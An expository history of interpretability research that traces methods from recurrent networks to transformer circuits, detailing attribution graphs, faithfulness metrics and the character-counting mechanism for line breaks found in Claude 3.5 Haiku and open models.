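When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by replacing the Texas features with California features, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". The test is necessary because the graph describes the replacement model, which may compute the same output through different steps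 than the original model.

Fixing the attention weights also leaves out part of the mechanism. For "red fox saw a red", such a graph could show that "fox" moved from position two to position five, but not why the head attended to position two, which is the main thing the induction circuit explains. A follow-up by Anthropic researchers later in 2025 reduced this gap by dividing attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. The error terms remain unexplained by definition, and the graphs satisfactorily explain only a minority of prompts.

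### Why recurrent networks had no close counterpart

Decades earlier, automaton extraction had offered an account of a recurrent network's whole mechanism, but the automaton's states and transitions did not correspond to parts of the network. Studies of recurrent networks have no close counterpart to circuits built from connected attention heads, largely because the architectures differ.

In a transformer, each attention head has a separate weight for every pair of positions. A researcher can test whether position five gets information from position two through a particular head by setting that one weight to zero. In a recurrent network, word two can affect the fifth state only through the updates at steps three, four and five. These updates all use the same recurrent matrix W, which also carries everything else the network remembers. No weight is specific to the route from word two to word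 five, so a researcher can't cut that route without disturbing others.

Patching positions is also less informative in a recurrent network. A one-layer recurrent network's later outputs depend on the past only through its current state, so copying that whole state between two sentences that end in the same words always succeeds completely, whatever the network has learned. Restoring the vector at one position of a transformer can fail, so the result at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL was informative.

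These obstacles do not rule out circuits in recurrent networks. A researcher can patch single units or directions, and Lakretz and colleagues traced two number units from their gates to their effect on the verb. Early translation networks combined recurrence with attention, so some of their routing was explicit. But the information that attention retrieved went back into a recurrent state, and these networks had no stack of heads in which one head could search through what another had copied. Earlier researchers had described individual heads in transformers, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the work on induction heads with moving from these to the interaction between pairs of heads.

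### Incomplete circuits and the choice of metric

Which components belong to a circuit depends partly on what the researcher measures. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 2, "John" has a logit of 1, and all other words together contribute 10 to the denominator of the softmax. The probability of "Mary" is then 37 per cent. A head that raises both names' logits by 1 increases this to 54 per cent but leaves the difference between the logits at 1. The head is therefore important if the researcher measures probability but has no effect on the logit difference. Both results are right, because the probability depends partly on how strongly the model predicts that a name comes next, while the logit difference reflects only its choice between the two names.

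Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method could also greatly alter a circuit's score. The 87 per cent figure for the name circuit therefore applies to one way of removing the other heads, on one family of sentences.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively and found that many different circuits could reproduce the same network's behavior, and that a single circuit could fit several interpretations. Larger models may be more constrained because they have to perform many tasks with the same weights, but they are too large to check by exhaustive search. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness as an open problem in mechanistic interpretability and warn that a partial explanation can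 create false confidence.

Causal abstraction can also become too easy to satisfy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm if the function matching activations to the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex. In experiments, language models with random weights passed the interchange test perfectly on the task with Mary and John, although they couldn't do the task. A sufficiently powerful matching function can do the computation itself, just as Hewitt and Liang's large probes could memorize random tags. Restricting the match to single directions or rotations prevents this, but then the test can miss variables that a network encodes in a more complicated way.

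## Counting characters in a line of text

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and the LSTM that Karpathy and colleagues trained on *War and Peace* both learned to predict where lines end in fixed-width text. In the LSTM, the researchers found a single cell that tracked line length. Ten years later, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out most of the mechanism in Haiku, from the lengths of single tokens to the prediction of a line break.

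The task is harder for Haiku than it looks because its input is a series of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. The text also doesn't state the line width. Each earlier line break only gives bounds on it, because the last word fitted on the line and the next one would not have. The model has to count the characters in the current line, subtract them from the width, and compare the result with the length of the next word, which it has not yet written.

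Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width. The researchers found the relevant features using an attribution graph and a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once.

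### Adding up token lengths

The vector that Haiku looks up for each token already reflects the token's length. A recurrent network could add each length to a running total as it read. But an attention head computes its output from a weighted average over earlier positions, and an average of token lengths does not grow as the line gets longer.

The heads in Haiku's first layer estimate the character count by using the last newline as a marker. For the first few tokens of a line, a head puts all its attention on the newline. After that, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, up to a maximum number. Suppose a head attends only to the newline for 4 tokens and can then spread its attention over up to 8. A typical token has about 4 characters, so while the head attends only to the newline, it contributes an estimate of 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Once the newline is out of range, the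 line must have at least 12 tokens, and the estimate is 12 × 4 = 48. The head also adjusts its output according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

This head's output doesn't distinguish a line of 15 tokens from one of 30, but other heads switch at different distances. The summed output of five first-layer heads predicts the character count with an R² of 0.93. Second-layer heads refine the estimate, and with eleven heads from both layers the R² is 0.97.

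### The character-count curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's early activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. The averages form a twisting curve in these six dimensions, which looks like a helix in the first three.

Ten features from the dictionary lie along the curve. Each responds to a range of character counts that overlaps with the next feature's range, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them.

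Linear regression alone would not have revealed the curve. It predicted the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, which suggests a single direction. But a helix also advances steadily along its axis, so a regression can fit well even when the activations curve around that axis.

The researchers give two reasons for the curve. The first is resolution, the ability to tell nearby counts apart. If 150 counts lay on a straight line, spaced widely enough to be distinguished despite noise, the vectors for high counts would have to be very long. The model also rescales its activations before each layer, which removes most of the information in a vector's length. On a curve, vectors can have similar lengths and still point in different directions. The second reason is that a curve can be rotated, and Haiku's next step depends on a rotation.

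### Comparing the count with the width

Haiku represents a completed line's width on a similar curve, at the newline that ends the line. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current count. Their query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the current line is nearly full.

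A simplified version shows why this works. Put counts and widths on a circle, at 2 degrees per character, and rotate one of them by 8 characters. The dot product of query and key is then

score = cos(2° × (width − count − 8))

The score depends only on the number of characters remaining, so the same head works at any width. With a single dimension, the head could only multiply the count by the width, and the product would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

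One circle gives a very broad peak. Adding two more dimensions, with a second circle that turns five times as fast, sharpens it. For a width of 50:

| Count | Characters remaining | Slow circle | Fast circle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 38 | 12 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.91 | −0.50 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 44 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.65 |

The score in the last row rises again far from the peak. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, which they call ringing, throughout Haiku's counting representations. They showed that it results from representing many distinguishable points in a few dimensions. Ringing does little harm, because the softmax gives the most weight to the highest score.

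Haiku has several boundary heads in the same layer, each with its own offset. One of them gives similar outputs at 5 and at 17 characters remaining, so it could not determine the number of characters remaining by itself. The sum of three heads' outputs gives a curve in two dimensions on which the possible numbers are evenly spaced. After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others.

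### Deciding whether the next word fits

In the researchers' main example, the line width is 50 characters. The current line is 42 characters long after the word "called", and the next word should be "aluminum", followed by a full stop. Adding these and the space before them would take ten characters, but only eight remain.

Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A weighted sum can therefore subtract one from the other:

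room to spare = characters remaining − characters needed

With eight characters remaining and ten needed for the next word, the result is 8 − 10 = −2, so the line should break. If the next word were "tin", the result would be 8 − 5 = 3, and the line could continue. If the characters remaining and the characters needed were represented along the same direction, the activation would contain only their sum, and the model could not distinguish eight remaining with ten needed from ten remaining with eight needed.

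The decision boundary in the space is flat. Gurnee and colleagues placed the boundary using average activations and tested it on real text, where its AUROC was 0.91. Some errors occurred because Haiku predicted a different next word.

In the example, Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79. The most influential feature in the attribution graph gets its main inputs from a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching boundary. This most influential feature makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

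Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how Haiku determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles words of several tokens.

### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses this curve, the researchers set the activations in the curve's leading dimensions to zero at one early layer. This greatly increased the loss where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere.

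They also replaced one count with another. At the word "called", they computed

new activation = old activation − average for a count of 42 + average for a count of c

and made a matching change at the word before. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. This is what the proposed mechanism predicts, since a count of 40 or less leaves room for "aluminum". A similar swap in the two dimensions for characters remaining also worked.

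A third test changed only the text. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they attended to the string "@@", which marks a place where a count might sensibly restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, it drew attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction.

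The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is particularly good evidence for the mechanism because the researchers predicted an error from what they knew about the heads and produced it with ordinary input instead of edited activations.

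### Why probing and patching were not enough

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, partly to see whether they needed features at all, but made little progress. They did not know that the model represented the line width separately from the character count, and did not expect to find the width only at newlines. They also started with one-dimensional regression probes, which can fit well (R² of 0.985) without revealing the curve.

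The researchers learned from the features which quantities to look for. At first, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines, and reading examples of text that activated them did not reveal how they differed. The differences became clear only when the researchers ran the features on text wrapped to known widths.

Explaining the computation through features also carries what Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The explanation has to list ten features for the character count, a similar family for the line width, and the interactions between them. Describing the same computation with curves replaces that list with one rotation. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the second is much easier to understand. However, it takes more of the researchers' time and is hard to apply unless they already know which variable changes along the curve. No general method yet finds such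 structures automatically.

### Looking for the curve in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the character count in five families of open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Accuracy at predicting line breaks did not depend on model size alone. Pythia-410M predicted 63.8 per cent of them correctly, while the much larger GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7 per cent. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that training data explains the difference.

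The stronger models had smooth, ordered curves like Haiku's, though they differed slightly in location and shape. Probes in the study from T-Tech read the count best somewhere between layers 3 and 18. In most models, three components accounted for at least 94 per cent of the variance. The study did not change any activations, so it can't show that the models use these curves.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the curve completed one turn in about 155 characters. This period probably depends partly on the range of counts included in the analysis, because two separately trained models would be unlikely to both learn a period so close to the line width the researchers chose.

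In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on the character count in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Removing the count's three leading components at layer 5 increased the distance between the model's line breaks and the correct position from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a line width of 150. Removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. This supports the claim that the model uses the count to decide where to break lines.

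They then trained a small set of added weights to move the activations at layer 5 onto an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

The result is weaker evidence for the helix than it first appears. Training the same weights to represent the count along a single direction did almost as well, with an error of 7.9. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes outside the helix, even though they had directly trained only the helix.

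In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found heads in Llama 3.1 70B that closely match the boundary heads. They asked the model for sentences of a given length, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Three heads in one layer tracked how much of the sentence was left, each most active over a different but overlapping range.

The model used the same heads when it had to infer a length. Given two random strings of equal length, it expected a third to end after the same number of characters. Patching the closing marks of the first two strings changed where it expected the third to end. Current position and target length lay on curves that the heads aligned, with the same ringing as in Haiku. Dunefsky and colleagues also found signs that the heads operated near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. Line breaking may therefore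 be one use of a more general way of counting down. Two of the three authors had worked on the Haiku study, so this is not an independent replication.

### The cell and the curve

One LSTM cell and a curve in six dimensions look like very different solutions, but the two networks had different problems to solve. The LSTM read one character at a time from a single book with a line break about every 70 characters. Unlike the transformer, it didn't have to add up token lengths or infer the line width. One cell could count characters by keeping its forget gate at 1 and adding −0.02 at each character, which would lower its value by 1.4 over a line.

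The methods may also explain some of the difference. Karpathy and colleagues looked at one cell at a time, so they would not have noticed a curve spread across several cells. Haiku's count also looks like a single number under a linear regression alone. Averaging the LSTM's states for each position in the line and applying PCA would show whether those states also follow a curve.

The evidence that the network uses its count is weaker for the LSTM than for Haiku. Karpathy and colleagues wrote that their cell "seems particularly well-tuned" for predicting line breaks, and they showed that the LSTM predicted these breaks better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters. But they did not test the cell itself by changing its value. Such a test could set the cell, 30 characters into a line, to the value it normally has after 65, and check whether the LSTM then expects the line to end.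 The substitution experiment on Haiku was a test of this kind.

The cell also accounts for only one variable. Karpathy and colleagues did not trace how the LSTM reset the cell at a new line, or how it compared the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues identified components for each main step, and could use their explanation to predict which strings would cause mistakes.

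The Haiku study took far more work than finding the line-length cell in the LSTM. That cell was one of several examples in a figure of colored text, and coloring the text was enough to find a plausible variable. The Haiku study had seven authors and needed a very large dictionary, attribution graphs, specially wrapped text and hundreds of probes. Most of the additional effort went into showing how the model computes the variable and uses it.

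The two line-length findings are similar, but the later paper documents no link to the earlier cell. The archival version, which Gurnee and colleagues released in January 2026, does not include the 2015 study among its 79 references. For earlier work on line breaking, it cites only a study that found newline prediction among the 400 main clusters of skills in a small Pythia model. A missing citation doesn't show that the researchers were unaware of the LSTM cell, which was well known, or that it had no influence on them. They knew that recurrent networks could count, because they cite a 2016 paper on how LSTM translators control the length of their output and a 2019 paper on counting in LSTMs.

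## How the methods reached transformer research

The field's people, citations and conferences are better evidence of whether transformer researchers learned their methods from those who had studied recurrent networks than one paper's reference list, which can't settle the question. These connections run through language research, computer vision and computational neuroscience, each of which contributed something different to transformer research.

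### Language research

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began publishing detailed analyses of LSTMs in about 2016. In October 2018, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen held a workshop called BlackboxNLP at one of the field's main conferences. Their report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), lists 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper award for correcting an LSTM in mid-sentence. Hiebert and colleagues clustered the hidden states of an LSTM language model, much as Elman had clustered those of his network. Verwimp and colleagues measured how small changes to earlier words affect an LSTM's state, and found traces of words from up to 30 steps back.

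Two submissions to the workshop studied the transformer, which was little more than a year old. Alishahi and colleagues wrote that not much was known about why it performed so well. Raganato and Tiedemann trained diagnostic classifiers on it, the same kind of probe that others at the workshop were using on LSTMs. They found information about syntax at every layer, while information about meaning was easier to decode from the higher layers.

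Yonatan Belinkov's career shows the same continuity. He co-wrote the 2016 study by Adi and colleagues that probed LSTM sentence vectors for length and word order. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), Belinkov and Glass pointed out that most such work measured only correlation, and suggested that methods from causal inference might help. Belinkov then co-wrote the 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues that applied such a method to GPT-2, and the 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues that made activation patching widely known.

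Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted automata from recurrent networks in 2017, then turned to transformers in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). They observed that recurrent networks have a natural counterpart in finite automata but that transformers had none, so they designed a small programming language to serve as one.

Belinkov and Glass also credit Elman with introducing methods "still relevant today", and name plotting activations over time, clustering, and projecting onto informative dimensions. This is good evidence that language researchers in 2018 knew Elman's work and saw their own as continuing it. It is weaker evidence that they learned the methods from Elman, because a survey can cite earlier work that few researchers had read.

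### Computer vision and the word "mechanistic"

Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", came to transformers from image classifiers but already knew recurrent networks well. In August 2015 Olah published *Understanding LSTM Networks*, a widely read explanation of the LSTM's gates. It recommended the blog post in which Karpathy had shown readable LSTM cells, though it didn't examine a trained network itself. The next month, Olah published a post comparing neural networks with functional programming, in which programmers build programs by combining functions. The post compared a recurrent network to "fold", a standard function that works through a list while carrying a running result. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat this second post as a forerunner of the later analogy between interpretability and reverse engineering software.

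At the time, machine learning research was mostly about images. At ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main NLP conferences. The dominant interpretability method was the saliency map, which colors each pixel of an image by how strongly a small change to it would affect the network's output. Confidence in these maps was falling. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues had shown that some saliency methods give much the same map after the network's weights are replaced with random ones.

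In posts from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Olah recalled a senior colleague at Google Brain whose dislike of saliency maps led them to dismiss all interpretability research. After starting an interpretability team at OpenAI, Olah used "mechanistic interpretability" for the study of how a network's weights correspond to algorithms, to show such skeptics that circuit analysis was different from saliency maps. The term, which had nothing to do with the research on LSTMs, first appeared in public in the Circuits articles, a series on vision models published from March 2020 to April 2021.

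The series opened with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. The authors called these claims speculative and said their evidence for the last one was anecdotal.

Their best-supported example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves, each in its own orientation. The researchers generated images that made a neuron fire strongly, looked at the photographs that excited it most, and drew artificial curves at many angles. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started.

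The researchers also read the mechanism from the weights. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an early, cruder curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights in this grid form a curve, so at each point along it, the later neuron responds to a short piece running in the right direction. Weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation are negative. To check this explanation, the researchers used it to set all the weights by hand, and the resulting detector behaved much like the original.

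In a larger circuit, spread over four layers, separate pathways detect dog heads facing left and right. The pathways inhibit each other and then feed into neurons that respond to heads facing either direction. Olah and colleagues were surprised that the network learned this, because it could have recognized dogs more crudely from a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts.

The first neural-network paper among the article's 44 references is Karpathy and colleagues' study of LSTM cells. The list also includes Radford and colleagues' work on the sentiment unit they found and a 2019 critique of that unit, but nothing by Elman or Giles and none of the studies of grammar in LSTMs. The acknowledgments thank Radford and Hendrik Strobelt, who had led the development of LSTMVis, a tool for tracing an LSTM's hidden states.

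The Circuits researchers cited earlier findings of readable units in recurrent networks as glimpses of structure, but nothing in their article suggests that they took their methods from this work. Some of the influence may first have gone from vision research to the study of recurrent networks. Karpathy, Johnson and Li were computer vision researchers, and Barez and colleagues describe the trio's LSTM study as extending an approach that Zeiler and Fergus had developed for image classifiers.

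Several Circuits researchers later moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they began studying language models. They kept the term "circuit" and the practice of tracing connections through weights, which led to the work on induction heads.

### Computational neuroscience

Olah and colleagues say that several of their tests are classic methods of visual neuroscience, such as collecting the images that excite a neuron and measuring how its response changes as an image rotates. They thank Brian Wandell, a vision scientist, for pressing them on not using such response curves and on the importance of studying neurons in families. They also thank Bruno Olshausen, a pioneer of the sparse coding research behind sparse autoencoders.

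Some methods for studying recurrent networks also came from neuroscience. Giulianelli and colleagues borrowed the design of their probing experiment from that field, and Sussillo, who works in computational neuroscience, brought fixed-point analysis to text classifiers. Fernando and Guitchounts drew on both lines of work when they studied transformers.

Neuroscientists were recording single cells and looking for what excited them long before Karpathy colored text by the value of a recurrent network's cell or Olah collected the images that excite an artificial neuron. The two methods may therefore be similar because they share this source, rather than because Olah copied Karpathy.

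### Two communities studying the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue most strongly that the newer field continued existing work without engaging with it. They grant that circuit analysis was new and important in computer vision. But when its practitioners moved to language models, NLP researchers were already probing those models, ablating neurons and studying attention heads. The newcomers had much the same goals and methods but a different culture. Many came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, because they worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, or shared results in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed.

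Later surveys support this account of the venues. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, noted that the most accessible introductions to the field were still scattered across blogs and lists. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, and found 23 publications from 2024 on mechanistic interpretability and machine learning, compared with 960 on interpretable machine learning. They note that such an index misses blogs and any relevant paper that doesn't use the term. A citation search can therefore overlook links between the communities.

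The word itself became ambiguous. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings:

| Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Research from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research in AI, especially on language models |

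Whether research on recurrent networks counts as mechanistic interpretability depends largely on the definition. Elman's plots of hidden states fit the broad technical definition but not the narrow one, because Elman never changed a state to see what would happen. The experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues fits the narrow technical definition but not the narrow cultural one.

Millière and Buckner (2024) draw a similar distinction in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They use "mechanistic interpretability" broadly, for any search for a network's parts, their interactions and their organization, but note that others often reserve it for a particular set of assumptions and intervention methods. A forum post, *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?*, reports that the term used to mean reverse engineering and now covers any use of a model's internals to understand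 its behavior. A commenter objected that it would be "perverse" to apply the term to linear probes, which need not reveal a mechanism.

As evidence of rediscovery, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite popular guides that start the history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, and the guide that credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues rather than to the 2020 papers. They also quote complaints from social media. Belinkov wrote in 2023 that a prominent paper on reading and controlling models' representations ignored about five years of earlier work. Jacob Andreas, another NLP researcher, joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Tim Davidson accused the newer community of rediscovering manifolds with unusual topologies. Sparse representations also had a history in NLP. For example, a 2018 method called SPINE made word vectors sparse and interpretable.

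Most of these complaints came from members of the older community, who naturally want credit for their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe also belong to that community. The posts show that these researchers saw a pattern of neglect, but not how common the neglect was. The activation-patching example is stronger evidence because anyone can check the dates.

In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022), Nanda writes that mechanistic interpretability "mostly feels distinct" from the wider study of models' internals in its culture, its research taste and the kinds of evidence that people care about. Nanda concedes that it is arguably a branch of that study and that the boundary is fuzzy. Its researchers more often take one model and one task and try to understand the computation completely. In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Nanda described the core of the field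 as understanding a single trained network, even if that takes much time and effort.

The ambition does make a difference. The studies of curve detectors and line breaking each explain a computation in far more detail than Karpathy and colleagues explained any LSTM cell. But Saphra and Wiegreffe dispute where the tools came from, and the added detail is little evidence of that, because a field can set new standards while borrowing its methods. Culture is also a poor basis for classifying methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Nanda's guide counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded ROME, the fact-editing method that relies on it.

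The two communities have since drawn closer. BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, where Nanda conceded that the newer community had made little use of specialized NLP venues. Many NLP researchers now use the term for their own work, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say this is partly because it attracts students and funding. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that researchers often classify probing as a mechanistic method, although probing is much older than mechanistic interpretability.

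### Inheritance, rediscovery and invention

Barez and colleagues present a broader history. They write that, "from today's perspective", the work of Elman, Giles, Omlin and Karpathy can count as part of mechanistic interpretability's past. They also mention Minsky and Papert's 1969 study of what simple networks can't compute. Saphra co-wrote both this history and the one with Wiegreffe, so the two are not independent.

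The early work is worth including because it shared an aim with current circuit research. When Giles and colleagues extracted an automaton, they wanted a complete procedure that a person could follow, as circuit researchers do now. In that respect, automaton extraction is closer to circuit discovery than most of the probing done in between. But a shared aim doesn't establish that one study led to another.

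Apart from citations and shared authors, the best evidence that transformer research inherited a method is a choice that two groups would be unlikely to make independently. PCA and clustering are too widely used to be good evidence. A more distinctive choice is to test whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject when a noun of a different number comes between them. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg used this test on LSTMs in 2016, as did Lakretz and colleagues in 2019, and researchers still use agreement to study transformers.

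A missing citation can be weak evidence that a method was rediscovered. Nanda's guide left out the early papers on activation patching, but citations still connect Meng and colleagues to the LSTM experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, so the method passed from one group to the next.

| Method | Best description | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Inherited from research on recurrent networks | The same researchers and workshop moved from LSTMs to transformers |
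| Activation patching | New operation within an inherited line of work | Citations lead back to interventions on an LSTM |
| Fixed-point analysis | Partly inherited, with roots in neuroscience | Fernando and Guitchounts cite the recurrent text classifiers |
| Reading single units | Known findings, but mostly separate methods | The Circuits articles cite LSTM units and credit visual neuroscience for their tests |
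| Clustering and projection | Inherited in language research, otherwise a parallel | Language researchers credit Elman, but the tools are standard |
| Automata and belief states | Parallel with a common source | Pollack and Shai and colleagues both draw on Crutchfield's work |
| Sparse autoencoders | Inherited from vision research | The method descends from sparse coding |
| Transformer circuits | New in language models, adapted from vision | The same researchers moved from image classifiers to transformers |

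None of these methods is a clear case of rediscovery, which would mean that the later researchers didn't know about the earlier work. Publications rarely show whether they did. Sparse autoencoders come closest, since NLP researchers had already made word vectors sparse to make them easier to interpret, but the newer work had a documented source in vision research.

The warnings about these methods are better candidates for rediscovery. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newer community is repeating old arguments about correlation and causation, and about how powerful a tool can be before its results reflect the tool rather than the network. The problem of untrained networks has also recurred, first with Elman's clusters in 1990, then with probes on LSTMs in 2018, and more recently with sparse autoencoders. Even here, rediscovery is hard to prove, because anyone who tests a method on an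 untrained network can run into the problem without having read about it.

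## What changed with very large models

Around 1990, researchers who studied the internals of recurrent networks mostly wanted to find out what such networks could do. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that thought depends on structured representations, which is why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In their view, a neural network either lacks such structure or just implements a conventional symbol system. Partly in reply, Elman asked whether a network without built-in rules could represent grammar, and one small network that did so was enough to show that it was possible.

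Giles and colleagues asked which automaton a network had learned, and they could check their answer because a program had generated the correct automaton. Researchers now often study a finished, general-purpose system to find out what information it has learned, what goals guide its behavior and whether its outputs conceal anything, but they have no known correct answers to check against. For instance, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released as a product five months earlier.

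| | Elman's network, 1991 | Network of Giles and colleagues, 1992 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 70 hidden units | Few enough units to divide their values into a grid | Undisclosed |
| Who trained it | Elman | Giles and colleagues | Anthropic, for commercial use |
| Known beforehand | The grammar behind the sentences | The automaton behind the labels, kept out of sight until the end | The architecture and training method, but not what the model had learned |
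| What counted as success | Hidden states that tracked number and embedding | An automaton that classified every test string correctly | Interventions that changed the output as predicted |

Theorists have changed their questions too. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes how early theorists asked what functions a simple model can represent, and later ones asked when learning from a limited sample carries over to new data. Theorists now try to describe and predict how complex trained systems behave, much as natural scientists do. Simon and colleagues stress that everything in a network can be measured, but the work is difficult because so many simple parts interact.

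Even before models became very large, researchers no longer had known correct answers to check their interpretations against. Karpathy's LSTM had at most 512 cells per layer, but nobody could say beforehand which kinds of cells a network trained on *War and Peace* should contain. Linguists could partly fill this gap because grammar specifies which verb form is correct. There is no comparable theory of what a general-purpose model should know or intend.

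### Features that nobody listed in advance

A probe needs labeled examples of a property the researcher already has in mind, such as sentence length. A model that can discuss law, chemistry and cooking represents far more properties than anyone could list. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders and related methods, which learn features from the activations alone. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 30 million features on Haiku. The largest had an average of 235 active features per token.

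Elman's clustering didn't use labels either, but he could recognize the branches of his tree because he had written the sentence templates himself, with slots such as "human noun". With Haiku, someone has to infer each feature's meaning from the texts that activate it.

The advantage is that researchers can find things they weren't looking for. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They expected it to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When they suppressed these features there and added one for "green", the last word tended to change. The same intervention at any other token had no effect. A researcher who expected improvisation would have had no reason to train a probe for future rhymes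 at the line break.

They found such features in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the dictionary may lack features for some planned words. The method can't distinguish between these explanations.

When researchers know what they are looking for, probes trained on labelled examples often work better than autoencoder features. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team expected a classifier built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 post, the team reports that this expectation was mostly false, though it still considers autoencoders a powerful tool for discovery.

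### Descriptions written and tested by models

Very large models have too many neurons and features for one person to describe by hand. At five minutes each, a person could describe 512 LSTM cells in about 43 hours, but would need almost 13 working years for the 307,200 feedforward neurons of GPT-2 XL and 1,250 working years for 30 million features.

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, Cammarata among them, automated it in 2023. Barez and colleagues describe the procedure, which researchers have since applied to autoencoder features too:

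1. A language model reads texts that strongly activate a unit and writes a description of what the unit responds to.
2. A second model, the simulator, uses only the description to predict the unit's activation at each token of new text.
3. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is the description's score.

Suppose a neuron's activations on "the old dog met wolf" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6. From the description "dogs", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.75. From "dogs and wolves", it predicts 10 for both animals, and the correlation rises to 0.98. The score is therefore higher when the description covers all the cases. It doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the model's output, which Karpathy's colored text didn't show either.

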